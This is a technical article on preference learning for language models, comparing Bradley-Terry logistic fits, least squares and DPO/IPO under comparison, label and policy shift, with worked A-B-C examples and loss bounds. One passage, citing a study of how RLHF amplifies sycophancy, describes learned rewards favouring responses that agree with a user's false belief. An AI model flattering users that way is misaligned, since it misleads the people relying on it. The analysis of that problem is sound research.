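# Bradley-Terry, least-squares and direct preference losses under distribution shift

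## Comparison data, preference probabilities and three kinds of shift

Preference learning fits statistical models to judgments of the form "this one is better than that one". Psychologists used such judgments to measure sensations, and mathematicians used game results to rate chess players. The method is now central to training language models. An annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses and marks the better one. A developer then uses many of these judgments to adjust the model to give more of the answers people choose.

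Developers can use annotators' judgments to adjust a language model in several ways. The usual method is to fit a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a numerical score and relates score differences to the odds of winning a comparison. Least squares also produces scores. Direct methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), skip separate scores and use the probabilities that the language model assigns to responses. If the judgments obey the Bradley-Terry model and annotators see every pair equally often, all of these methods rank the responses in the same order. Real data can violate both conditions, and after training, the annotators and the model's responses can differ from those in the dataset. The methods then give different results, and which results are still usable depends on what changed.

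### What a preference dataset contains

A record in a preference dataset holds a prompt, two responses and a label for the winner. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that people find choosing between two responses much easier than giving calibrated grades. They write each record as a triplet of prompt, winner and loser, and split the distribution of triplets into two parts.

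The *preference probability*, p(y beats y′), is the chance that a randomly drawn judgment favours response y over response y′ for the given prompt. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, place the randomness in the choice of the person, so p(y beats y′) is the share of people who would pick y. This number can be near one half even if everyone is certain. A value of 0.55 could describe a population of people who are unsure, or one in which 55% are certain of y and 45% are certain of y′. With one judgment per person, the two populations produce the same data.

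The data also depend on the *comparison distribution*, which is how often annotators see each pair, regardless of which response wins. Multiplying a pair's frequency by p(y beats y′) gives the share of all records in which y beats y′. Suppose one pair has 1,000 records and its first response wins 550 of them, while another pair has ten records and its first response wins nine. Whoever assembled the dataset determined the counts of 1,000 and ten, and the annotators' choices determined the win rates of 55% and 90%.

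Much of the theory assumes *independent sampling*, in which both responses come independently from one distribution, μ (mu), so the ordered pair (y, y′) has probability μ(y)μ(y′). In practice μ is often the language model before preference training. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) make this assumption in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, with the convention that a response beats itself half the time. The assumption fails when a developer takes every winner from a "good" generator and every loser from a "bad" one. Pukdee and colleagues discuss that design because it guarantees that the Bradley-Terry model holds, provided the two draws are independent given the prompt.

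### Scores and link functions

With 100 responses to one prompt there are 4,950 pairs, and so 4,950 preference probabilities. A score model tries to explain them all with one number per response, s(y), also called a reward. The *link function* turns a score difference into a preference probability. (Statisticians often give that name to the inverse function, from probability to difference.) The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic function:

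p(y beats y′) = σ(s(y) − s(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The same assumption is simpler in *log-odds*, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), because under Bradley-Terry the log-odds of a preference equal the score difference. A 60% preference corresponds to a difference of 0.41 and a 90% preference to 2.20. Adding a constant to every score changes no difference, so 100 responses have only 99 free scores. In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe a trade-off in which the model is economical but cannot express most of the preference patterns that 4,950 free probabilities, one for each pair, could form.

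The idea of a latent scale goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in 1927 supposed that each item evokes a sensation of varying strength and that people choose the item with the stronger sensation. His version leads to the normal curve instead of the logistic one. Ernst Zermelo wrote down the logistic version for chess tournaments at about the same time, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. They add that the logistic and normal versions usually give very similar fits in practice. However, according to *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017), the choice between two models of Thurstone's type can significantly affect statistical inference of their parameters.

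Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the method of paired comparisons*, showed that the usual procedure for placing items on Thurstone's scale is a least-squares estimate. Least-squares methods choose scores whose differences are as close as possible, in squared error, to a target computed from the data. The target may be the log-odds or the preference probability minus one half. The standard Bradley-Terry fit instead minimises the *logistic loss*, the negative log-likelihood of the observed judgments under the model.

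### From scores to a policy

A language model's *policy*, π, is the probability it gives to each response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which grew out of work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, a neural network called a reward model learns to score any prompt and response, including responses that no annotator has seen. The developer then trains the policy to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for leaving the *reference policy*, π_ref, from which training starts. For a single prompt, which the notation can leave out, the objective is to maximise

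E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from π, r is the reward, and KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over responses from π. This Kullback-Leibler divergence is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as they part. The positive number β sets the price of departing.

If the policy can take any form, the solution is exact:

π_r(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

with Z the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes one substitution. Take logarithms in the formula, solve for r(y), and put the result into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π. The second is largest, at zero, when π equals π_r.

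So the reference policy acts as a starting weight and the reward multiplies it. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and are the only ones available, and one has a reward higher by 1. At β = 1 the optimum gives the better one 73% of the probability, at β = 0.5 it gives 88%, and at β = 0.1 more than 99.99%. A response to which the reference policy gives probability zero stays at zero, however high its reward. (Readers who turn to the original papers will find other symbols: Azar and colleagues write τ for β, while Chen and colleagues use β for its reciprocal.)

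In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) solved the formula for the reward: r(y) = β log(π_r(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z. The last term cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The remaining term, β times the log-ratio of policy to reference, is the *implicit reward*. Rafailov and colleagues used it as the score in the logistic loss and trained the policy on comparisons alone, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. In a paper first released in October 2023, Azar and colleagues proposed IPO, which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, because they were worried that DPO's penalty becomes ineffective when the judgments on a pair are unanimous. Many variants have followed, though *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the effect of a false Bradley-Terry assumption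 on DPO as less studied.

### An example with three responses

In an invented example, a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. A beats B 55% of the time, A beats C 60%, and B beats C 90%. This pattern could plausibly arise if C is a draft with mistakes and B is the same draft corrected, so nearly everyone prefers B to C. A takes a different approach. Readers are divided when they compare it with either B or C, but a small majority prefers A each time.

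By majority vote A wins both of its contests, which makes it what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner. Another way to rank the responses is by *average win rate*, a response's mean probability of beating a response drawn from μ:

w(y) = the sum over all y′ of μ(y′) · p(y beats y′).

This is also known as the Borda score. When A, B and C are equally common, the figures come out as follows.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
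|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 55% | 60% | 55.0% |
| B | 45% | 50% | 90% | 61.7% |
| C | 40% | 10% | 50% | 33.3% |

B is ahead on average, although it loses to A more often than not. Excluding each response's tie with itself, B's two win probabilities add up to 1.35 and A's to 1.15. B's advantage comes entirely from its comparisons with C, so it depends on C's share of μ. The difference in win rates is w(A) − w(B) = 0.05(μ(A) + μ(B)) − 0.30μ(C). The two win rates are equal when C makes up one seventh of μ, and A leads when C's share is smaller.

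No set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce this example. Odds multiply along a chain under that model, so odds of 11 to 9 for A over B and 9 to 1 for B over C imply odds of 11 to 1 for A over C, or 91.7%. The actual figure is 60%. Changing the link function does not help, because Thurstone's model and the wider family that Fang and colleagues survey all imply *strong stochastic transitivity*. This means that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two probabilities, here 90%. An estimator that assumes such scores is *misspecified* for this example, meaning that its model class does not contain the process that generated the data, so a logistic fit must get at least one of the three probabilities wrong.

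Likewise, the two rankings can conflict only when Bradley-Terry fails. When it holds, a response with a higher score is more likely to beat any given opponent than a response with a lower score. Its average win rate is therefore higher under any μ, and the ranking by average win rate agrees with the majority votes.

### Comparison shift, label shift and policy shift

*Comparison shift* is a change in which pairs annotators see, with the preference probabilities unchanged. It routinely occurs when developers add pairs generated by the current model to an older dataset, a practice that Chen and colleagues describe. Suppose the early model produced A, B and C equally often, and the improved one produces A and B 45% of the time each and C only 10%. Under the new μ, the average win rates are 53.25% for A and 51.75% for B, so A now leads instead of B, even though no annotator's preferences have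 changed.

*Label shift* is a change in the preference probabilities themselves. It can happen when a team replaces human annotators with a language model that grades responses, hires annotators from another country, or writes stricter instructions. The preference probability is an average over the people asked, so changing the mix of people can also change it. Suppose one group prefers A to B 70% of the time and another 40%. If each group supplies half the judgments, the average is the 55% of the example. If the second group supplies three quarters of them, the average falls to 47.5% and the majority switches to B, though neither group has changed its views and the annotators still see the same pairs.

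*Policy shift* is the gap between the responses that annotators compared and the responses that the trained policy produces. In the standard RLHF recipe, the compared responses come from the model before preference training, and training then moves the policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly. One reason Rafailov and colleagues give for the KL penalty is that it keeps the policy from moving too far from the responses on which the reward model is accurate. According to Azar and colleagues, RLHF relies on two approximations: that pairwise preferences can be replaced with scores, and that the reward model generalises to the policy's own responses.

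Direct methods have a similar problem because they often reuse public comparisons of another model's responses. When the model that generated the data is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a reference policy on the winning responses to reduce its mismatch with that model. *Coverage* is how well the compared responses represent those a policy may produce, and it is usually measured by a ratio of probabilities.

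Correcting one kind of shift can cause another. For example, a developer may try to address policy shift by collecting new comparisons between the trained policy's own responses, which changes the comparison distribution. If the new labels come from new annotators, the preference probabilities may also change. Chen and colleagues study the loop in which each round's policy influences the next round's pairs and reference policy. They prove that for some settings the loop oscillates without settling, and that for others it concentrates nearly all probability on very few responses.

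### Reliability with unlimited and with finite data

An estimator can be reliable in the sense that it recovers the right scores, or at least the right order, from unlimited data. With unlimited data, the estimator has the exact preference probability of every pair that the comparison distribution includes, so any remaining error comes from its assumptions. If true Bradley-Terry scores exist, they are the natural target. In the example they do not exist, and either A, the majority winner, or B, the leader on average when the three are equally common, could defensibly be ranked first. The majority winner suits a developer who wants an answer that no alternative would defeat in a vote, and the average suits one who cares about performance against a typical alternative.

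Reliability can also mean a small error with the finite number of judgments a developer can afford. The number needed depends heavily on how close the contest is. For a pair that splits 55 to 45, a 95% margin of error of five percentage points requires roughly 380 independent judgments, whereas ten judgments will nearly always show that B beats C. Small samples can also make a preference look stronger than it is. Azar and colleagues consider a true preference of 80% that looks like 100% because only a few people gave a judgment. With three judgments, all three favour the better response 51% of the time. With a single judgment per pair, the observed frequency is always 0 or 1, and the log-odds of either are infinite. Neural reward models and policies can still work with so few judgments because they share information between pairs, so their accuracy on any one pair depends partly on assumptions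 about the others.

More data reduces only this second kind of error. If C is as common as A and B, an estimator of average win rates will put B first. More judgments on the same mix of pairs will make B's lead more certain, but B still won't be the majority winner. Similarly, under shift, a developer can know last year's preference probabilities to three decimal places and still be wrong about what this year's annotators prefer.

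## Fitting a Bradley-Terry model with the logistic loss

The logistic loss on a single judgment is −log of the probability the model gave to the winner. It is 0.11 if that probability was 90% and 2.30 if it was 10%. With unlimited data, the minimum of the average loss depends on how often each pair of responses is compared and how often each response in the pair wins.

### The loss as a weighted divergence

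Take one pair, y and y′, with preference probability p, and let q = σ(s(y) − s(y′)) be the probability under the model. A share p of the judgments incur −log q and the rest incur −log(1 − q), so the mean loss on the pair is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

Here H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of the judgments, and KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p / q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − q)) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, this time between two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. The entropy comes from disagreement among annotators, and no choice of scores can reduce it. The divergence depends on the fit and is zero when q = p.

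Averaging over pairs, with c(y, y′) for the comparison distribution, gives

L(s) = constant + Σ c(y, y′) · KL( p(y beats y′) ‖ σ(s(y) − s(y′)) ).

Pukdee and colleagues prove this decomposition for any distribution of prompts, winners and losers. The preference probabilities are the targets, and the comparison distribution supplies the weights. The fit returns the set of probabilities nearest to the targets among those that some scores can produce, which is called a projection. Pukdee and colleagues cite Halbert White's 1982 paper on misspecified models, the standard reference for the result that maximum likelihood under a false model converges to the member of the model class with the smallest divergence from the truth.

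The divergence penalises overconfidence heavily. Modelling a 90% preference as 99% gives a divergence of 0.14, about seven times as much as modelling a 50% preference as 60%.

### When true scores exist

If true Bradley-Terry scores exist, they make every divergence in the sum zero, so they minimise the loss whatever the weights. Any other minimiser must also match the preference probability of every pair that annotators compare. Pukdee and colleagues state this for compared pairs only. If chains of comparisons link all the responses, the difference between any two scores is the sum of the known differences along a chain between them, so the scores are unique up to a common additive constant.

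The weights no longer matter when the true probabilities fit a Bradley-Terry model. Suppose that, in the example with responses A, B and C, A's win rate over C rises from 60% to 91.7%, the figure that the other two probabilities imply. The fit then puts A 0.20 above B and B 2.20 above C, whether A-B pairs make up 1% of the data or 90%. So with unlimited data, comparison shift does no harm, provided that the new mix of pairs still connects the responses. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) points out that if the mix splits them into separate groups, no amount of data can rank a response in one group against a response in another. This is because adding a constant to every score in one group would leave all the observed probabilities unchanged.

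A fitted model also gives probabilities for pairs that nobody compared, by multiplying the odds along a chain of compared pairs. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) examines how errors pass through this calculation. In its example, i beats k 99% of the time and k beats j 2% of the time, which implies that i beats j 67% of the time. Two training runs might learn 98.01% and 99.99% for the first probability, each within about one point of the truth. The probability that i beats j is then 50% in one run and 99.5% in the other (the paper gives 96% for the second, which does not follow from these numbers). Even a correct model can be unreliable on uncompared pairs when the preferences it chains together are nearly unanimous.

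### Which preferences a score can express

Write f(y, y′) for the log-odds that y beats y′. If f is a difference of scores, then around any three responses the scores cancel:

f(y₁, y₂) + f(y₂, y₃) + f(y₃, y₁) = 0.

In the original example, the sum for A, B and C is 0.20 + 2.20 − 0.41 = 1.99, so no scores fit.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* gives a short proof of the converse. Let s(y) = f(y, y₀) for any fixed reference response y₀. If f sums to zero around the triangle y, y′, y₀, then f(y, y′) = s(y) − s(y′), which is the Bradley-Terry model. For 100 responses, it is therefore enough to check the 4,851 triangles that include y₀, out of 161,700.

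This condition is much stricter than having a consistent order. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 80% of the time. The majority preferences fit the order A, B, C, but the triangle sum is 1.39. Under Bradley-Terry, odds of 4 to 1 for A over B and for B over C would imply odds of 16 to 1 for A over C, or 94%.

The condition also applies only to closed loops of comparisons. If annotators never compare A with B, the two remaining pairs form no loop, and scores can match both exactly, whatever their probabilities. A perfect fit to the observed pairs is therefore weak evidence for the model when the data contain few loops.

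Pukdee and colleagues also show why Bradley-Terry holds when winners come from a "good" generator and losers come independently from a "bad" one. Write p₊ and p₋ for the two generators' distributions of responses to a prompt. The record "y won, y′ lost" has probability p₊(y)p₋(y′), and the reversed record has p₊(y′)p₋(y). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds of y over y′, and these odds are a ratio of two terms that each involve only one response. So Bradley-Terry holds exactly, with score

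s(y) = log( p₊(y) / p₋(y) ).

These scores reflect how the two generators differ, so they measure quality only to the extent that the generators differ in quality. If the good generator also writes longer answers, length will raise the score. In this design, changing a generator can change the preference probabilities as well as the mix of pairs, and this can change the ranking. Suppose the good generator produces A, B and C with probabilities 50%, 40% and 10%, and the bad one with 20%, 30% and 50%. A then beats B in 65% of the records that contain both. If a new bad generator produces A 30% of the time and B 20%, the figure falls to 45%, and B ranks above A.

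Pukdee and colleagues suggest using the independence condition as a diagnostic, and warn that Bradley-Terry may be wrong when, for instance, each winner is an edited version of the loser. However, independence is sufficient but not necessary for the model. When the same two responses are always compared, the winner determines the loser, yet one score difference fits the data. Their converse theorem is therefore weaker. If Bradley-Terry holds, some dataset with independent winners and losers has the same preference probabilities, but it need not be the dataset at hand. A failed independence test is a reason to check, where the data allow it, whether the log-odds around triangles of responses sum to zero. Pooling annotators with different tastes is another common cause of non-zero sums.

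### The A, B, C example under different mixes of pairs

At the minimum of the loss, its derivative with respect to each score is zero. For a response y this gives

Σ c(y, y′) · [ p(y beats y′) − σ(s(y) − s(y′)) ] = 0,

with the sum over its opponents y′. In other words, each response wins as often overall under the fitted model as it does in the data, although the wins may come against different opponents.

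With three responses, these equations require the product of frequency and error to have the same magnitude for all three pairs, so a pair that is twice as common as another has half the error. When all three pairs are equally common, each fitted probability is off by 12.3 percentage points. The fit lowers A's chance of beating B from 55% to 43%, lowers B's chance of beating C from 90% to 78%, and raises A's chance of beating C from 60% to 72%. B gets the highest score, although A beats B in the data.

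The table gives the fit for other mixes, rounded to the nearest percentage point.

| Pairs in the data | A beats B | A beats C | B beats C | Order of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 55% | 60% | 90% | none fits |
| All three equally common | 43% | 72% | 78% | B, A, C |
| A-B 3 times as common as each other pair | 50% | 75% | 75% | A and B tie |
| A-B 4.5 times as common | 52% | 76% | 74% | A, B, C |
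| No A-B pairs | 14% | 60% | 90% | B, A, C |
| No A-C pairs | 55% | 92% | 90% | A, B, C |
| No B-C pairs | 55% | 60% | 55% | A, B, C |

The third row is easy to check. If A and B have the same score, the model must give them the same chance against C. When A-C and B-C pairs are equally common, the best single value is 75%, halfway between 60% and 90%. The error is 15 points on each of those pairs and 5 points on A-B, so frequency times error is equal across the pairs only when A-B pairs are three times as common as A-C or B-C pairs. The fit ranks A first above that ratio and B first below it.

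In each of the last three rows, the model fits the two observed pairs exactly, and all of its error is on the missing pair. When the A-B pairs are missing, the model infers the odds between A and B from their records against C. B has 9 to 1 odds of beating C and A has 3 to 2, so the model gives B 6 to 1 odds of beating A, or an 86% chance, when the true chance is 45%. The loss on the observed pairs is as low as any model could achieve, so neither the training data nor a held-out sample of the same pairs would reveal the mistake.

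Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that this dependence on the data is general. Under independent sampling, if the best Bradley-Terry fit gets any preference probability wrong, there is another distribution over the same responses for which the fitted scores have different gaps. They state the result for the gap between the two responses whose probability was wrong, but their printed proof shows a change in the gap between one of those two and at least one other response. A misspecified logistic fit therefore has no single set of scores to recover, and the reward it learns depends on the comparisons used to fit it.

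With more data, the fit converges to those relative scores. Pukdee and colleagues tested this with simulated preferences over 16 items. They altered a set of Bradley-Terry preferences so that it no longer fit the model but had the same projection, then trained on samples from both versions. With 131,072 records, the typical error in the scores, relative to the projection, was 0.07 for the altered preferences and 0.10 for the originals. The average error in the preference probabilities was 6.6 percentage points for the altered preferences and 2.8 for the originals. The scores therefore converged about equally well in both cases, even though they gave less accurate probabilities for the altered preferences. The experiment kept the sampling scheme fixed, so it supports the projection result but doesn't test the effect of a shift.

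### Ranking by average win rate

Independent sampling simplifies the equations. The pair (y, y′) has weight μ(y)μ(y′), the factor μ(y) cancels, and what remains is

Σ μ(y′) · p(y beats y′) = Σ μ(y′) · σ(s(y) − s(y′)).

The left side is the true average win rate of y, and the right side is its average win rate under the fitted model. Munos and colleagues prove that the two are equal for every response that μ can produce. In the fitted model, a response with a higher score also has a higher average win rate, so ranking these responses by fitted score gives the same order as ranking them by true average win rate, whether or not Bradley-Terry holds.

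The result explains the fits for A, B and C. B has a higher average win rate than A when all three are equally common, and A overtakes B only when C's share of μ is below one seventh. If A and B divide the rest equally, a C share of exactly one seventh makes A-B pairs three times as common as A-C pairs or B-C pairs, which is the ratio at which the table shows a tie.

Independent sampling matters because it gives every response the same mix of opponents. Under other designs, one response may face mostly weak opponents. The logistic fit then adjusts for the opponents' strength, as estimated by their scores, but the accuracy of this adjustment depends on how well the Bradley-Terry model describes the preferences.

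The equality also shows when misspecification does not change the ranking. If the preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, the condition that A, B and C violate, a response that beats another at least half the time also does at least as well as the other against every opponent. Its average win rate is then at least as high under any μ, so a logistic fit to independently sampled pairs never reverses a majority. Thurstone's normal-curve model implies this condition. If that model generated the judgments, a logistic fit would get the probabilities slightly wrong but the order right under any μ.

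Other designs lack this protection. Suppose that among four responses, A beats B 55% of the time, A beats C 80%, C beats D 80% and B beats D 95%. These probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity if, for example, B beats C 80% of the time and A beats D 95%. If annotators see only the pairs A-C, C-D and B-D, the fitted scores put A 2.77 above D and B 2.94 above D, so B ranks above A even though the majority prefers A.

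A policy that mixes responses can have a higher average score than a rival and still lose to it more often than not, even when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose scores are 0, log 9 and log 2. A policy that produces the first response two thirds of the time and the second one third of the time has an average score of 0.73, above the third response's 0.69. Yet the third response beats that policy in 50 of every 99 comparisons. This happens because the average score increases with the size of a lead, while a win counts once however large the lead is.

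### How much loss the misfit costs

The triangle sums measure how far preferences are from Bradley-Terry, and *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* uses them to bound the logistic loss. The paper defines the *triangle-curl*, I, as the average squared triangle sum over three responses drawn independently from μ. In the example with equal shares, the three responses are all different with probability 2/9, and otherwise the sum is zero. So I = (2/9) · 1.99² ≈ 0.88.

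The bounds apply to the excess loss, which is the part above the entropy. The upper bound on the lowest excess loss that a class of score functions can reach is

(1/8) · (approximation error of the class) + I / 24.

The approximation error is the mean squared distance between the best score differences in the class and those of an ideal, unrestricted score function. The bound assumes independent sampling, preference probabilities that sum to one across the two orderings of a pair, and log-odds with a finite mean square. The last assumption rules out unanimous preferences, whose log-odds are infinite.

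The lower bound is

δ² · I / 6.

It needs the further assumption that every true probability and every probability the class can produce lies strictly between δ and 1 − δ.

Both bounds come from the curvature of the loss. The second derivative of the loss on a pair with respect to the modelled log-odds is q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4, so an error of size e in the log-odds adds at most e²/8. The mean squared error splits, as in Pythagoras's theorem, into a part that depends on the class and a remainder of I/3 that no scores can remove. Multiplying 1/8 by 1/3 gives the 1/24 in the upper bound. When the probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the curvature is at least δ², and the same steps give the lower bound.

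For A, B and C in equal shares, the best achievable excess loss is 0.026. The upper bound is 0.037, and the lower bound, with δ just under 0.1, is about 0.0015. Leaving out the approximation error, the upper bound is 1/(4δ²) times the lower bound. That factor is 25 here and would be 2,500 with preferences as strong as 99%. The lower bound shows that some loss remains, but it is a poor estimate of how much when preferences are strong.

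A larger reward model does not reduce the triangle-curl term I/24, because it still gives each response one number, and the differences between these numbers sum to zero around every triangle of responses. The paper shows that, for networks built from rectified linear units, the approximation error shrinks towards zero as depth and width grow, but the triangle-curl term stays the same. Removing this term requires a model that takes both responses as input together and outputs a preference probability, like the one Munos and colleagues train. Such a model can express any pattern of preferences, but it no longer supplies a score to maximise.

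Even the removable part can shrink slowly. It falls at least as fast as the product of the depth and width parameters, raised to the power −4β/d, where β, at most 1, measures the smoothness of the ideal scores and d is the number of input coordinates. With β = 1 and d = 100, halving this bound requires a product about 34 million times larger. The bound is pessimistic because it covers every function of the given smoothness, and real scores may have a simpler structure that networks can exploit.

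The excess loss also limits how many pairs the scores put in the wrong order. Accuracy on pairs, meaning agreement with individual judgments, falls short of the best possible by at most the square root of twice the excess loss. In the example, this bound is 23 percentage points. The actual shortfall is 2.2 points, because the only pair in the wrong order is A-B, where the majority is small.

Sometimes a developer cares more about groups of responses than about single pairs. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study when a learned reward favours responses that agree with a user's false belief over responses that correct it. If Bradley-Terry holds, the agreeing responses have the higher average reward exactly when their average log-odds of being preferred are positive, where the average is over pairs with one response from each group. The average preference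 probability can instead favour the group with the lower average reward. Suppose an agreeing response wins 60% of the time against 90% of the corrections and 1% of the time against the other 10%. It wins 54% of the time overall, but its average log-odds are −0.09, so the corrections have the higher average reward.

When the model is wrong, Shapira and colleagues can guarantee which way the reward leans only if the average log-odds exceed ε / (δ(1 − δ)). Here ε is the average error of the fitted probabilities on those pairs, and all the true and fitted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With ε = 5 percentage points and δ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.56, which corresponds to a preference of about 64%. Below that threshold, the reward might lean either way, depending on where the errors fall.

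### Finite data, margins and connectivity

With finite data, a logistic fit may not exist. If one response has won every comparison, raising its score always lowers the loss, so no finite score is best. As Bong and Rinaldo recount, Zermelo and later Lester Ford proved that a fit exists exactly when, however one divides the responses into two groups, some member of the first group has beaten some member of the second. Bong and Rinaldo also give a way to predict, before collecting any judgments, whether this condition is likely to hold. Their criterion uses the Fisher information, which measures how much information the judgments provide about the scores. Each pair contributes its frequency times p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one response beats the other, so a judgment on an evenly matched pair provides about 25 times as much information about the score gap as one on a pair that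 splits 99 to 1.

The choice of which pairs to compare also affects how precisely the scores are estimated. With 100 evenly matched responses, one design might spread the judgments equally over all 4,950 pairs, while another arranges the responses in a chain and compares only neighbours. Both designs connect all the responses, so both recover the correct scores in the limit. In large samples, however, the chain needs 99 times as many judgments to estimate the gap between its two ends with the same precision, because the errors of its 99 steps add up. A comparison shift that would do no harm with unlimited data can therefore make estimates much less precise when the number of judgments is fixed.

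Pukdee and colleagues extend this idea to reward models that share information between responses. They define *connectivity* as the smallest ratio, over any two score functions in the model class, of how much the functions disagree about the compared pairs to how much they disagree about the responses in the test distribution. If connectivity is near zero, two functions can be almost the same on the data and still differ widely at test time. When every response has its own free score, connectivity reduces to a standard measure of how well connected the comparison graph is.

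Their accuracy guarantee combines connectivity with the *margin*, the true score difference between two responses. Choose any threshold k. With high probability, the share of test pairs in the right order is at least

(share of pairs with margin k or more) − D · (complexity term) / (k² · connectivity),

where D is a constant. The complexity term grows with the richness of the model class and falls with the number of records. Pairs with margins below k count as lost, and the second term limits how many of the others an estimation error can reverse. The result assumes that Bradley-Terry holds and that the model class contains the true scores.

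In simulations with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues spread the scores out evenly without changing their order, and accuracy rose substantially when data were scarce. They also varied how often strong responses appeared as losers. Connectivity fell when this happened very often or very rarely. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing the losers to maximise connectivity helped only when margins were already large.

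*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* gives a finite-sample bound that does not assume Bradley-Terry. It adds two terms to the upper bound above, one for the richness of the model class and one for sampling error. If scores lie between −3 and 3, the sampling term at 95% confidence is 0.16 with 10,000 judgments. It takes about 390,000 judgments to reduce that term to 0.026, which is the entire loss due to misfit in the A, B, C example. These are worst-case figures, and the actual sampling error is usually much smaller.

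Pukdee and colleagues also measured margins and connectivity on real data. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on one of the four, UltraFeedback, after relabelling its test pairs with a strong reward model. Training on UltraFeedback gave 82% accuracy. SHP, which had the highest connectivity to the test set but the smallest margins, gave 78%. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF had margins almost as large as UltraFeedback's but much lower connectivity, and they gave 74% and 75%. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to those two datasets' emphasis on safety, since UltraFeedback covers more general instructions. The pattern fits their theory, but four datasets are few. The datasets also differ in who labelled them and by what criteria, so the experiment can't separate the effect of comparing different responses from the effect of different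 preferences.

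## Fitting scores by least squares

Least squares replaces the search for the best logistic fit with a single system of linear equations. It turns each pair of responses into a number g(y, y′), the strength of the preference for y over y′, and chooses scores whose differences come as close as possible to those numbers. With c(y, y′) for the comparison distribution and each pair counted once, the scores minimise

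Σ c(y, y′) · [ s(y) − s(y′) − g(y, y′) ]².

The name covers two methods, which use different quantities for g. The *probability version* uses p(y beats y′) − ½, so a 90% preference becomes 0.40. The *log-odds version* uses the log-odds, so the same preference becomes 2.20. (A third choice, the inverse of the cumulative normal curve, gives the procedure that Mosteller analysed for Thurstone's scale.) With unlimited data, the log-odds version recovers true Bradley-Terry scores from any set of pairs that connects the responses, but the probability version can still put responses in the wrong order.

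Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, list both quantities among four ways to turn ratings or choices into pairwise numbers. Their method, which later papers call HodgeRank, weights each pair by the number of times people compared it. They had in mind data such as Netflix's film ratings, where 99% of the possible ratings are missing and a few popular films receive most of the rest. Preference datasets have similar gaps and imbalances.

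### The linear system

At the minimum, the derivative of the sum with respect to each score is zero. For a response y this gives the *normal equation*

Σ c(y, y′) · [ s(y) − s(y′) ] = Σ c(y, y′) · g(y, y′),

with both sums over its opponents y′. Dividing by the total frequency of y's comparisons gives a simple reading. The score of y is a weighted average, over its opponents, of the opponent's score plus y's margin over that opponent. A response that merely ties with strong opponents can therefore outrank one that beats weak ones. Plain counts of wins make no such adjustment, because, as Fang and colleagues note, they ignore indirect comparisons.

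The equations form a linear system L s = b, where b(y) is the right-hand side of the equation for y. Each diagonal entry of the matrix L is the total frequency of comparisons involving one response, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the frequency of comparisons between two responses. L is the weighted *Laplacian* of the graph whose vertices are the responses and whose edges are the compared pairs. Each row of L sums to zero, so connected comparisons again determine the scores only up to an additive constant.

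In the example with responses A, B and C, the probability targets are 0.05 for A over B, 0.10 for A over C and 0.40 for B over C. With a weight of 1 on each pair, the system is

2s(A) − s(B) − s(C) = 0.15
−s(A) + 2s(B) − s(C) = 0.35
−s(A) − s(B) + 2s(C) = −0.50.

If the scores add up to zero, the solution is 0.050 for A, 0.117 for B and −0.167 for C. B scores highest, as in the logistic fit.

Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013), in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, solve the same kind of system but give every observed pair a weight of 1, however many judgments it has. This removes the effect of pair frequencies, but the result still depends on which pairs annotators saw. It also means that a pair with two judgments counts as much as a pair with two thousand. If annotators saw every pair, a bound in the paper implies that the root-mean-square error in the scores is no larger than that in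 the targets.

### Splitting preferences into scores and loops

Let r(y, y′) be the residual, the part of g(y, y′) that the score difference leaves unexplained. The normal equations require each response's residuals, weighted by frequency, to add up to zero. The residuals therefore behave like an electric current with no source. As much enters each point as leaves it, so the whole flow runs in loops. Jiang and colleagues use this fact to split any set of targets into a part that scores explain and a cyclic part. The squares of the two parts add up to the total:

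Σ c · g² = Σ c · [ s(y) − s(y′) ]² + Σ c · r².

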